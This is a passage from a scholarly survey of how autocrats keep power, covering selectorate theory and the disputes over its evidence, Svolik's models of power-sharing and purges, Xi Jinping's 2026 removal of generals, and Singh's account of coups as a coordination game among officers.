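A ruler would therefore choose a small *W* and a large *S*, while people outside the coalition want *W* to be large. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) explains why the interests of coalition members are more complicated. A larger coalition divides private goods among more people, but it also forces the ruler to spend more of the revenue on his supporters.

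The simplified formula produces this pattern. With revenue of $100 million, a selectorate of 1,000 people and a discount factor of 0.9, as before, each member of a coalition of 200 receives about $61,000. If the ruler removed half of them, the survivors would each get about $110,000. If the coalition grew to include the whole selectorate, each member would get $100,000, plus the benefit of any public goods that came with the expansion. A member of a middle-sized coalition could therefore support either a purge he expected to survive or democratisation. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that middle-sized coalitions seldom last. *Coups* (2025), an article that extends the theory, argues that a coup is more likely when the coalition is near the size that is worst for its members.

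### Tenure, corruption and public goods

The theory predicts that rulers with small coalitions and large selectorates will last longest, keep the most money for themselves, tolerate the most corruption and provide the fewest public goods. The prediction about tenure doesn't follow directly from the basic game, because in its equilibrium an established ruler always pays his supporters just enough to keep them loyal and so never falls. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore treat the money he has left over as a measure of his security. A ruler who normally pays out 10% of his revenue can double his supporters' pay in a crisis, but one who already pays out 90% cannot.

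Some broad facts fit the theory. In their 2008 article, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that democratic leaders keep their jobs about half as long as autocrats on average, and that the gap is much wider when the comparison includes only dictators who survive their first year. According to the theory, that year is dangerous because the new ruler has not yet settled whom he will keep, so a supporter who suspects he will be dropped has good reason to defect first. McGovern's figures on the length of reigns show the same early losses. But the risk would also appear to fall over time if some rulers were simply weaker than others and lost power first.

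Monarchies are harder to explain. The theory groups them with juntas because both have few supporters and few potential replacements, so a king's supporters should be about as expensive and as disloyal as a general's. But Geddes and colleagues found that monarchs lose office far less often than military dictators, so something other than *W* and *S* must be protecting kings. Perhaps rules of succession leave fewer people with a plausible claim to the throne, but the basic game can't show this because it assumes there is always another challenger.

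A strong loyalty norm can also keep an incompetent ruler in office. *Making Autocracy Work* (2007), a study of why some autocracies perform well, concludes that the selectorate will remove a bad leader only if its own hold on power does not depend too much on him. In the simplified example, ten supporters in a selectorate of ten can replace an incompetent ruler and lose nothing, but in a selectorate of 1,000, each of them would have a 99 percent chance of losing his place.

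### The dispute over the evidence

Across the dozens of statistical tests in *The Logic of Political Survival*, countries with larger winning coalitions had faster growth, lower illiteracy, higher life expectancy, better access to clean water and more spending on health and education. But countries with large coalitions are usually democracies, so the book also had to show that coalition size mattered apart from the other features of democracy.

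Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the book's method could not separate the effect of coalition size (*W*) from that of democracy. Suppose that democracies with large coalitions have better schools. Part of the difference is associated with coalition size alone, part with democracy alone, and part with both. An ordinary regression that includes both variables does not use the shared part to estimate either effect. The book instead used residualization, which meant removing from its measure of democracy everything that *W* and *S* could predict, then entering only the remainder as a control. That gave *W* credit for the whole shared part.

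Clarke and Stone prove that the resulting estimate for *W* is the same as if democracy were left out of the regression. They also show this with data on government spending, where a regression on *W* alone gives a coefficient of 7.76 and adding the residual version of democracy doesn't change it.

Clarke and Stone then reran the book's main tests with democracy and the other controls entered in the ordinary way. In one of the original results, moving from the smallest coalition to the largest raised government spending by 2.3 percent of GDP, but in the corrected version it lowered spending by 4.5 percent. Of the 70 coefficients they re-estimated, 28 lost statistical significance and five became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. The book had estimated that the largest coalitions added almost 13.5 years to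 life expectancy, which Clarke and Stone found was more than four times too large. The estimated effect on illiteracy was about three times too large.

The other 37 coefficients kept their sign and remained significant, although many shrank. A few, such as those for trade and the number of doctors, held steady or grew. But the results presented in the book as most important, including those for economic growth and civil liberties, did not hold up.

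Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of residualization and ran new tests without it, controlling for the parts of democracy that are not in their measure of *W*. Coalition size now had the predicted, statistically significant effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits, and it explained more of the variation than the other parts of democracy did for 25 of them.

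The new tests answer the objection about method, but the data are still crude. The book's measure of *W* takes only five values and its measure of *S* only three, and both come from general descriptions of political institutions. Clarke and Stone had also tried another measure of *W/S*, taken from work by the political scientist G. Bingham Powell. With that measure, two results supported the theory, ten went against it and 17 were not significant. They accept that the theory may be right and that the fault may lie in the data.

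The most serious weakness of these tests for understanding a dictator's relations with his own supporters is that they can hardly detect the loyalty norm. The book's measures of *W* and *W/S* have a correlation of 0.99, so a regression cannot separate the effect of having few supporters from the effect of having supporters who are easy to replace. In the regression on government spending, larger selectorates were associated with higher spending, both before and after the correction. The simplified formula implies the opposite, because a ruler with more potential replacements should be able to spend less. Total government spending is a poor measure of what a ruler pays his supporters, so this result neither refutes nor supports the loyalty norm.

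Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, who had continued to develop the theory, replaced the old measure in *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022). They built the new one from V-Dem, a project in which country experts rate political institutions, and compared it with eight common measures of regime type, testing how well each accounted for 30 measures of government policy. The new indicator generally did better, both among all countries and among non-democracies alone. The result for non-democracies is more relevant here because it cannot simply reflect the gap between democracies and dictatorships. It still cannot establish that coalition size causes the differences in policy, since autocracies with larger coalitions may also have stronger parties, freer newspapers or more capable officials.

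### Counting a coalition inside a dictatorship

In a democracy, anyone can work out *S* and *W* from the electoral law before a vote, but dictatorships seldom have a law that defines whose support is enough to hold power. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a later article, Gallagher and Hanson doubt that the two concepts are much use where formal rules for replacing a ruler are absent or make no difference.

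Syria in 2000 illustrates the difficulty. Bashar al-Assad's winning coalition presumably included most of the generals and security chiefs whom Bronson named, though perhaps he could have managed without one or two. His selectorate might have been a few dozen senior Alawi officers, all the members of the ruling Baath Party, or every adult who could vote in the referendum. With a coalition of ten, the simplified formula gives almost the same price whether the selectorate is the party or the whole electorate, but a higher one if it is only 20 officers. Often we learn who was essential only when somebody defects and the ruler falls. If we define the coalition by who brought him down, the theory can't predict outcomes because it can explain any of them afterward.

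China is another difficult case because the Communist Party's Central Committee has some influence over the choice of top leaders, but those leaders appoint the officials who sit on it. The political scientist Susan Shirk calls this "reciprocal accountability". These leaders can change the membership of the selectorate, so they face a different problem from rulers who must work with the one they inherit.

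Gallagher and Hanson also compare the book's numbers with the history of East Asia. China, Vietnam and North Korea have the same values of *W* and *S* for nearly the whole period, but China and Vietnam reformed and grew quickly while North Korea stayed poor. By the book's numbers, the Philippines should have grown much faster than Taiwan or South Korea between 1950 and 1970, but it grew more slowly. Gallagher and Hanson think that what coalition members want matters at least as much as how many there are. Deng Xiaoping and his allies brought in provincial officials who gained from market reform, and so had reason to support more of it, while hardly changing the number of people at the top. The basic model cannot explain this because it assumes that all supporters want the same things.

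A few countries cannot refute a theory about averages, but Gallagher and Hanson cite other research which found that autocracies have both the best and the worst economic records. If small coalitions can produce either, we can infer little about how a ruler will govern from the fact that his coalition is small.

Researchers have tried several more direct measures of coalitions. Bormann and Hug, in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, add up the population shares of ethnic groups. The groups that do not face political discrimination form the selectorate, and those represented in power form the winning coalition. This method separates *S* from *W*, but it gives a village schoolteacher the same weight as a general from the same group.

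In *Behind the Throne*, Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 1,000 country experts which social groups had kept regimes in power, covering some 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. They found that autocracies' support coalitions varied considerably in size, and that institutional differences explained only part of this variation. They conclude that earlier studies, which inferred coalition size from a country's institutions, probably contained considerable error. The experts sometimes disagreed about who supported a regime. Three out of four counted the military among the supporters of Mobutu Sese Seko's regime in Zaire in 1980, but they were evenly divided over whether it supported the Saudi regime in 1997.

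Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026) use the same data in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* and report that regimes with larger and more varied coalitions last longer, even among autocracies. An otherwise average regime has about a 10 percent chance of breaking down in the following year if one social group supports it, and a less than 4 percent chance if ten or more do.

This is consistent with the advice to keep the coalition small, which concerns a leader's own survival. Kiflemariam and Knutsen study the survival of regimes, which can outlast many leaders. The support groups they count include large parts of society, such as the urban middle class, that have no direct part in decisions. A regime could have the support of millions of farmers while its ruler needs only a few generals to stay in office.

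Their results for different kinds of breakdown fit this reading. In their estimates, a larger coalition reduces the risk of a popular uprising but not of a military coup. They also write that narrow coalitions are more vulnerable to coups, but these estimates do not support that claim.

### What the basic model leaves out

In the original theory, people outside the selectorate can work less if taxes are too high, but they cannot revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added revolution in their 2008 article. Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, make people more productive but also help them organise against the government. A ruler who fears a revolt can provide more public goods to give people less reason to rebel, or take these freedoms away to make rebellion harder. His choice depends partly on where his money comes from. Taking the freedoms away shrinks the economy,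 which hurts a ruler who relies on taxes more than one who has oil or foreign aid. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that governments with oil or aid income tend to respond to revolutionary threats by cutting public goods and becoming more authoritarian, while others provide more and democratise.

Gallagher and Hanson object that this version still treats public goods as a single quantity. A ruler in the model cannot build more schools while restricting the press, yet China, South Korea and Taiwan combined economic development with repression. When Chinese state firms laid off more than 30 million workers between 1997 and 2001, the authorities often paid strikers their back wages and jailed the strike leaders. The objection is good, but treating the freedoms that help people organise as a separate kind of good would answer much of it.

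The original game also assumes that a new ruler discovers all his favourites at once. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita 2023) lets him learn gradually. At first, only some of his supporters deserve his trust, and he does not know which. In each period he has a fixed chance of detecting each unsuitable supporter, and he replaces those he detects. If half of his first coalition is unsuitable and the chance of detection is 20 percent, a supporter begins with a 10 percent risk of removal per period. For those who remain, the risk falls to about 5 percent after five periods and about 2 percent after ten.

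As supporters become more confident of keeping their places, the ruler can pay them less. Consistent with this, Melnick and colleagues find that the longer leaders stay in power, the fewer benefits and freedoms they provide, and the larger the share of private goods among the benefits that remain. The effect is smaller than that of coalition size and also appears in democracies.

In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add coups, purges, revolts and the ruler's health to the theory. They expect a ruler who mainly fears the public to enlarge his coalition, and one who mainly fears his own supporters to purge them and shrink it. They estimate the risk of each threat from conditions such as the leader's health, his experience and the state of the economy, and find that these estimates predict institutional change at least as well as actual coups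 and revolts do. This makes sense if rulers act early, because many of the plots they feared most will never have become coups. When the risks from the public and from supporters are both high, institutions become volatile and the direction of change is hard to predict.

Even with these additions, the theory barely accounts for differences in power among supporters. In the basic game, each member of the coalition counts equally and anyone in the selectorate could take his place. A general with tanks near the palace can do more harm than a provincial party secretary, and fewer people could do his job. In the general theory, a minority with most of the money or weapons can form a winning coalition, but the formula does not allow for such people to be paid more than the rest.

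The simplified example suggests how much this could matter. If a country has 1,000 party members of suitable rank, but only 12 have the training required for the ruler's ten essential posts, the relevant selectorate for those posts is 12. The ruler's bill is then 40 instead of 10, because a large party reduces what the ruler must pay ordinary members but not specialists.

The basic game also leaves out violence. A supporter who backs the losing side suffers no penalty, and a fallen ruler loses only his income. In a real dictatorship either may be imprisoned or killed, which makes people more reluctant to join a plot and rulers more determined to stay in power. In the game, a single defection can bring the ruler down, so supporters never have to find one another, agree on a plan and keep it secret. A real ruler may survive while paying less than the formula requires if he can keep his supporters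 from acting together.

Finally, the ruler in the game always pays what he has offered for the current round. The challenger must also make his first payment, so only his later promises are in doubt. A real ruler can promise his supporters a generous share of the spoils and then arrest them instead of paying.

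## Sharing power when no promise can be enforced

A ruler and his allies could both gain from a fixed division of power. The allies would have less reason to plot and could count on their posts and incomes. But a promise to share power is harder to enforce than a promise of money. A ruler who underpays a general this year can make it up to him next year, but if he takes away the general's troops, the general loses the means to hold him to the bargain.

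### How a ruler outgrows his allies

Svolik modelled how such a bargain breaks down in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009). The ruler starts as first among equals, too weak to govern without his allies. From time to time he can try to take more power, for example by replacing the head of the secret police with his own man. The allies don't see much of this, and what they do see is ambiguous. If the ruler says he dismissed the police chief for corruption, the charge may be true. The allies can deter him only by threatening to replace him, which Svolik calls a rebellion, and a rebellion may fail. They therefore let some power grabs pass. Each successful grab strengthens the ruler and makes a later rebellion less likely to succeed, so the allies have even more reason to tolerate the next grab.

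The allies hesitate to rebel because a suspicious appointment may not be part of a power grab. Suppose, for illustration, that the ruler attempts a grab in one year out of five. A suspicious appointment occurs in 80 percent of the years with a grab and 20 percent of the years without one. Half of these appointments would then occur in years without a grab, so if the allies rebelled at every one, half of their rebellions would be against a ruler who had kept his word.

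Svolik concludes that a ruler can rise from first among equals to unchallengeable autocrat, but that few rulers will, because they have to get away with several power grabs in a row. If a ruler needed five and each had a 60 percent chance of going unpunished, he would succeed about 8 percent of the time. His real odds would be somewhat better, since each success makes the next more likely.

Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, work out when an ally will join a rebellion. He joins if

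*s* > ρ(*b* + *r*)

where *s* is his estimate of what a challenger is offering him, *b* is what the present ruler pays him, *r* is the punishment for joining a rebellion that fails, and ρ is the share of the allies who must rebel for it to succeed.

Let *b* be 4, *r* be 6 and ρ be one-half. Each ally hears of the offer privately, so an ally who is exactly undecided can't tell whether the others value it more or less than he does. He therefore considers every turnout equally likely and puts the chance that the rebellion fails at one-half. If he stays loyal, he keeps his income of 4 only if the rebellion fails, so he expects 2. If he joins, he expects the value of the offer minus half of 6, or 3. The two expected payoffs are equal when the offer is worth 5.

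This calculation assumes that a rebel who loses is punished but still gets what the challenger offered, such as a high post in an exile movement. If a failed rebel got only the punishment, the offer would have to be worth 10.

An ally whom the ruler has cheated of his 4 will rebel for anything above 3. But that minimum rises with the ruler's own power. Suppose governing takes 60 percent of the country's power, counting troops, money and followers. A ruler who holds 20 percent needs allies with another 40, which leaves outsiders with 40 percent. A challenger who unites the outsiders still needs 20 percent from the ruler's camp, or half of the allies. As the ruler grows stronger, he keeps fewer allies, but the challenger still needs 20 percent, which is a larger share of them.

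| Ruler's own power | Allies' power | Share of allies who must rebel | Offer needed to move a cheated ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 50% | 3.0 |
| 30% | 30% | 67% | 4.0 |
| 35% | 25% | 80% | 4.8 |
| 40% | 20% | 100% | 6.0 |

Once the ruler holds more than 40 percent of the power, everyone else together has less than the 60 percent needed to govern, so no rebellion can succeed. He still needs some helpers until he reaches 60 percent himself.

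### Contested and established autocracy

Svolik calls a dictatorship a contested autocracy while the ruler's allies can credibly threaten him, and an established autocracy once they no longer can. Machiavelli drew a similar line between the King of France, who could not take away his barons' privileges "without endangering himself", and the Ottoman sultan, whose ministers were his slaves.

Stalin went from sharing power with the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's main decision-making body, to dominating it. Before the purges of 1936–38, according to Boix and Svolik, its members made important decisions together and generally followed its rules on membership, agenda and procedure. After the purges the rules were almost the same, but Stalin made decisions with four to eight men whom he picked and dropped as he liked. They met when and where he chose, often late at night, and kept no record.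 Svolik (2012), in *And Then There Was One!*, quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who divides all of Soviet history into oligarchy and dictatorship and finds dictatorship only under Stalin.

Two later episodes suggest that the balance of power was the deciding factor. During the Second World War, Stalin's associates gained some independence because he needed them to run the war effort. As soon as it ended, he attacked several of them to restore his position. Between 1950 and 1952, when his health was declining and he was often away from Moscow, his associates met without him about 40 times a year and set up committees with fixed members and agendas. Ideology and the party's rules do not easily explain this change in procedure, since neither had changed. The change also shows that even an established autocrat can lose some of his power.

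*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) describes a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that offers one possible reason these men didn't combine against Stalin earlier. In the model, any group can eliminate the others if it has more power than they do, but its members can't make a binding promise not to eliminate one another next. If four men have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker ones have 12 between them, enough to remove the strongest. Afterwards they are safe from one another. Any two could remove the third, but the weaker of those two won't agree to it, because he would then be alone with a stronger man. Acemoglu and colleagues compare the man with 10 to Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's former police chief, whom the other leaders removed after Stalin's death.

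If a fifth man with power of 20 joins, the other four have a combined power of 22 and could remove him. But the man with power of 10 knows he would be next and refuses to help, so all five stay. If this is right, Stalin was safe partly because Beria, his most dangerous subordinate, needed him alive, though we can't learn from the model whether Beria saw it that way.

Mao Zedong fits the distinction less neatly. Svolik cites historians of China for the view that Mao "listened to interests within the system" before 1958 but later overrode them. In 1958 he launched the Great Leap Forward, a crash programme of industrialisation and collective farming that ended in famine. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised it the next year, Mao dismissed him and the other leaders went along. But after the famine Mao left much of the daily business of government to Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping,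 and he got rid of them only through the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution. In 1971 his chosen successor, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash while fleeing the country. According to the official account, Lin had plotted to kill Mao. If so, Mao still faced some threat from his allies, but none of them removed him, and he died in office in 1976.

The distinction helps explain why long-ruling dictators such as Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi tend to die in office or fall to outsiders. Their allies can no longer mount a successful rebellion. Fidel Castro retired in 2008 after half a century in power.

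This explanation is circular if we call a ruler established only because no insider removed him. There is separate evidence that Stalin was established, such as who attended the meetings and who set the agenda, but there is much less for many other rulers. A long reign is weak evidence on its own, because rulers who were vulnerable for any reason will mostly have fallen early.

### What a politburo can do

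Secrecy causes trouble even when the ruler is honest. In Boix and Svolik's model, some years bring in revenue and others bring in none, and only the ruler knows which years are which. If the allies always believed him when he said there was no money, he would say so every year. They therefore have to threaten rebellion whenever he fails to pay, even when he really has no money.

A council that reviews revenue and spending removes this problem. Suppose that four years in ten are bad, that the allies are due 40 percent of the revenue in good years, and that a rebellion succeeds half the time. Without a council, the ruler faces a rebellion in every bad year, so even an honest ruler has a 20 percent chance of losing power each year. This makes honesty worth less to him, and he will keep his promise to share power only if he values next year's income at 80 percent or more of this year's. With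 a council, 69 percent is enough. A ruler who values next year's income at 75 percent will therefore keep his promise only if there is a council.

The council helps only while the allies can still remove the ruler. If a rebellion's chance of success falls to one in ten, then even with a council, he will refrain from stealing only if he values next year's income at 92 percent or more of this year's. A ruler who values it at 75 percent will steal, and his allies will learn exactly how much he is taking but be unable to stop him.

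Fixed rules also make a grab for power easier to recognise. Svolik's main example is China after Deng Xiaoping's reforms in the 1980s. The leading party and government bodies began to meet regularly, and a president could serve no more than two five-year terms. Allies may argue for months over whether a new police chief is a threat, but they can easily tell when a president has stayed past his second term. The rules restrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led evenly balanced coalitions, but not Deng himself, whose following far exceeded anyone else's.

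Collective leadership returned to the Soviet Union after Stalin's death, and in 1957 several members of the Politburo used it to try to unseat Khrushchev. They suspected that his growing habit of acting alone was a prelude to getting rid of them. They failed, but unlike Stalin's colleagues in the 1930s, they had noticed the danger in time to act.

Allies also need to know that the others will act if one of them is cheated, and Myerson emphasizes this more. The absolute ruler in his model faces no pressure from third parties, so he can cheat one captain without losing the rest. If the captains meet at a court or council and regard the mistreatment of one as a threat to all, he risks losing them all by cheating any one of them. A ruler who needs supporters therefore has good reason to set up a body that could bring him down, because it makes his promises believable. Magaloni (2008) similarly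 argues in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that a dictator has an interest in a ruling party that makes power-sharing credible, because it leaves him less exposed to conspiracies and coups.

Boix and Svolik accept that shared expectations could work in principle, but doubt that they decide whether people risk their lives in a rebellion. They think the distribution of power and the rewards for loyalty matter more. If expectations mattered most, an old and respected council might still restrain a ruler who has grown strong. Boix and Svolik instead expect the council to survive in name only, as the Politburo did under Stalin.

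There is fairly good evidence that institutions help regimes. Mexico had more than 50 presidents in the four decades after independence in 1821. After the party that later became the PRI was founded in 1929, presidents came to hand over power peacefully every six years. In a statistical analysis, Boix and Svolik also find that dictators with such institutions last longer and are less likely to lose power in an economic downturn. But much of the legislature's apparent effect may come from the strength of the ruler's allies, because he is most likely to accept a legislature when they are strong enough to demand one, and strong allies would restrain him even without one.

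The political scientist Anne Meng objects that many of these bodies do not constrain the ruler. Boix and Svolik found that 80 to 90 percent of dictatorships from 1950 to 1990 had at least one political party, and most had a legislature. Institutions this common cannot explain why only some dictators share power. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) also track term limits, multi-party elections and ethnically mixed cabinets in autocracies worldwide.

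The objection is right about parties and legislatures as researchers usually count them, and it is compatible with Svolik's theory, in which institutions work only if backed by force. It is more useful to ask whether the allies hold something the ruler can't easily take back. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, give the example of regimes founded by rebels, which are typically very durable. To win a long war, a rebel leader has to give his commanders real control over troops. The commanders keep that control after victory, and years of fighting together have given them and the leader reason to trust each other's promises.

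### When rulers purge

A leader who purges a rival also alerts everyone who might be next. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In 1999 Pakistan's elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad and least able to respond. Within 17 hours the army had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif and the new army chief.

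Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, disputes the usual view that rulers purge when they most fear a coup, because that is when a purge is most likely to provoke one. Sudduth also doubts that secrecy, which is central to Svolik's model, explains how rulers get away with purges. Many purges are deliberately public. Saddam Hussein announced the names of suspected officers in front of their colleagues, and Kim Jong Un dismissed his powerful uncle at a party meeting.

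In Sudduth's model the allies see everything. They strike at once if

*p*₁ > *p*₂ / (1 + *c*)

where *p*₁ is a coup's chance of success now, *p*₂ is what its chance would be later without a purge, and *c* is the severity of the purge. Suppose that a coup has a 60 percent chance both now and later. Any purge would leave the allies weaker than they are today, so they act before it takes effect, and the ruler does better to leave them alone. But suppose they are disorganised this year, with a 30 percent chance, and expect to be back at 60 percent next year. The ruler can then carry out a purge that halves their future chance. They will still have 30 percent next year, so they gain nothing by acting now.

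He can also pay them less. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the spoils, allies with a 60 percent chance of winning can demand 48 percent of the total, but only 24 percent after the purge.

Sudduth argues that a successful coup creates this kind of temporary weakness. It shows everyone that enough armed men support the new ruler, so few will join a plot against him until that information is out of date. A few months after Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969, he dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major el-Atta, later attempted a coup, but other officers refused to join him and Nimeiry's forces defeated it.

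To test the argument, Sudduth used news reports to record purges of officers and security chiefs under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. Leaders purged in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Those who had come to power by coup were less likely than other leaders to fall to a coup in their first few years, and more likely to purge in roughly their first five. Other leaders were at greatest risk of a coup at the start of their rule and purged least then. Selectorate theory's prediction that new rulers are especially vulnerable therefore held in these data only for those who had not taken power by coup. Leaders also purged more often, and removed more senior officers, when the estimated risk of a coup was below their country's usual level.

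These results are evidence against the idea that rulers purge simply because they fear a coup, but they don't settle what causes what, since a new ruler who dismisses his rivals at once may be safe because he did so. The estimate of coup risk also depends partly on how the ruler came to power and how long he has ruled, so the comparison within countries partly repeats the earlier one. The cases of Obote and Sharif support Sudduth's mechanism more directly, since both men moved against commanders who still had the army's support.

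Baturo and Olar point out that a ruler can also weaken his inner circle through gradual dismissals, without a highly publicized purge. When Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus faced enormous protests after a rigged election in 2020, the only notable member of the elite to desert him was a former minister of culture. Baturo and Olar think that fear of the ruler and uncertainty about who will win don't fully explain such loyalty. If they are right, we need to know how a ruler has treated individual officials over the years, which a yearly count of purges doesn't record.

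### Xi Jinping and his generals

In his 2012 book, Svolik used China as his example of institutions that worked. Xi Jinping became party leader that November. In 2018 the legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms, and in 2022 Xi began a third term at the head of the party. Term limits are supposed to make this kind of violation obvious, and it was obvious, but nobody stopped him.

Xi has since removed much of the military leadership. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which has a party version and a state version with the same members. In January 2026 the authorities began investigating its vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and another member, Liu Zhenli (The News International, *China removes top generals from Military Commission*, 2026). In June the legislature expelled six other generals (Phoebe Zhang, *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing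 anti-corruption drive*, 2026). On August 28 Zhang Youxia and Liu lost their seats on the state commission, which left two active members out of an original seven, including Xi (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026).

Both men were then expelled from the party and the armed forces in September. *Xi purges top generals for ‘disloyalty’* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the official allegations were disloyalty and corruption. Important military posts were still vacant on September 23, according to *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (The Straits Times, 2026). In February, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated that Xi had probably purged more than 100 senior commanders since 2022, according to *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening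 Purges* (Li, 2026).

Zhang Youxia had been a close ally of Xi. In the basic selectorate game, an established ruler has no reason to drop a supporter he has chosen to keep. In Svolik's account, the ruler may have a strong reason to do so, because a respected general with combat experience and a following in the army could still threaten him.

The timing is consistent with Sudduth's argument. Sharif lost power within a day of dismissing his army chief, whereas Xi faced no coup in the eight months between the start of the investigation and the two generals' expulsion. This suggests China's officers were unable or unwilling to act together, but it doesn't show why Xi wanted the two men gone. Outsiders can't check the charge of disloyalty, and if Zhang and Liu were plotting, the case would also fit the older view that rulers purge when they feel threatened.

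Xi will have to fill the empty seats eventually. The new members will owe their places to him, and it may be years before any of them has a following like Zhang's.

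## How a coup succeeds or fails: what officers expect of each other

A general's following protects him only if his followers expect one another to act. Coup plotters have the same difficulty. They are usually a small group, and most of the army knows nothing of their plan and may dislike it. Yet about half of all coup attempts succeed, because plotters only need most officers to believe the coup will succeed and don't have to defeat the rest of the army or win it over.

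In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, which he defines as a situation where "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). When a coup begins, a few officers are committed to it and perhaps a few to the ruler. The rest are undecided. They want to be on the winning side, since the winner will decide who is promoted and who is imprisoned, and they don't want to fight other soldiers. Each tries to guess what the others will do. If most of them expect the coup to win, they join it or stand aside, and it wins even if few of them wanted it.

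### When an officer joins

An officer hears that a coup has begun and must choose a side before he knows who will win. The invented numbers below for his gains and losses show how much depends on his guess.

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins the coup | 1 | −3 |
| He stays loyal and opposes it | −1 | 0 |

If he puts the chance of success at *p*, joining is worth *p* − 3(1 − *p*) to him and staying loyal is worth −*p*. Joining is better when 5*p* is greater than 3, so he joins if he thinks success is more than 60 percent likely. If the penalty for joining a failed coup rises from 3 to 8, he joins only if he thinks success is more than 80 percent likely.

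Suppose all officers have the original payoffs and the coup succeeds if most of them join. If they all think success is 70 percent likely, they all join and it succeeds, but if they all think it is 50 percent likely, they stay loyal and it fails. The army's weapons and its opinion of the ruler are the same in both cases.

An officer's opinion of the ruler has little effect on whether he joins a coup. Suppose he hates the ruler and would gain another 2 if the ruler fell. One officer seldom decides the outcome, so he would get those 2 whether or not he took part, and his threshold stays at 60 percent. His convictions change the threshold only if he cares about his own conduct. If acting on his beliefs is worth 1 to him, win or lose, the threshold falls to 40 percent. If the shame of breaking his oath would take 1 away from his payoff, it rises to 80 percent.

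A ruler can deter officers by punishing failed plotters more harshly, but only if he spares those who stayed loyal. An officer who expects the same punishment either way has nothing to lose by joining the plot. In the interview *Why Turkey’s coup failed, according to an expert* (2016), Singh explains that governments seldom kill large numbers of soldiers after a failed coup because such killings, like a purge, would alarm officers who had no part in the coup. Governments more often put loyalists in command.

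Real officers can also wait. If neither side punishes an officer for doing nothing, waiting is worth 0 to him whatever happens. He then joins only above 75 percent, and he never gains by defending the ruler. A few plotters can therefore defeat a large army, because the ruler needs his officers to defend him and most of them are waiting to see who wins.

### The coup as a battle or an election

An older account, associated with Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*, treats a coup as a battle won by the stronger and more skilful side. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach's (2017) review of Singh's book, summarises Singh's objection that both sides hold back because they hope to govern the country afterwards and don't want to ruin it in a civil war. Whoever expects to lose therefore usually surrenders or flees. Officers also told Singh that they would not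 sacrifice their men for a lost cause, which helps explain why most coups kill few people.

Foreign troops have less reason to hold back, because they are not firing on their own colleagues. According to ADF Magazine, the Nigerian Air Force intervened in the failed coup attempt in Benin in December 2025. The battle account therefore explains this case at least as well as Singh's.

In another account, a coup is like an election in which soldiers vote for the side they prefer. Orbach heard a historian of Nazi Germany describe the plot of July 20, 1944, as the country's "last ballot", in which only the generals voted, nearly all of them for Hitler. But most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They said they had chosen the likely winner, for their own sake and their soldiers'. Such recollections are weak evidence by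 themselves, because an officer who backed an unpopular government has reason to say later that he was only being prudent.

The three accounts often predict the same result, because officers will usually expect a strong or popular side to win. The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 helps distinguish them. The plotters, who included top military leaders, had far more troops than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. According to Singh, as Orbach retells it, Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. Although the story was misleading, the plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and they called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

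The failure of the August 1991 Soviet coup is difficult to explain as a battle, in which the stronger side wins. It is easier to explain as an election, in which the side with more support wins, because Yeltsin had been elected president of Russia only two months earlier. Hugo Chávez's failed 1992 coup in Venezuela is better evidence against the election account. It had widespread support, and Singh attributes its failure to a garbled message that left other soldiers unsure what was happening.

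### Rank and the odds of success

Singh also assembled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and sorted them by the leaders' rank. According to Hale (2018), in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup*, Singh found that almost 70 percent of attempts led by generals succeeded, compared with just over 40 percent for majors and colonels and under 30 percent for junior officers and enlisted men. Singh argues that generals have the connections and influence to make a coup's outcome look already decided, while a captain must first persuade people that he has important backers.

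Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found an even wider gap in 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. They divided the leaders by political position instead of rank, and found that insiders succeeded in 76 percent of their attempts, compared with 29 percent for outsiders. Gamal Abdel Nasser, for example, was a colonel in both of his Egyptian coups, but they count him as an outsider in 1952 and as an insider in 1954, when he belonged to the ruling junta.

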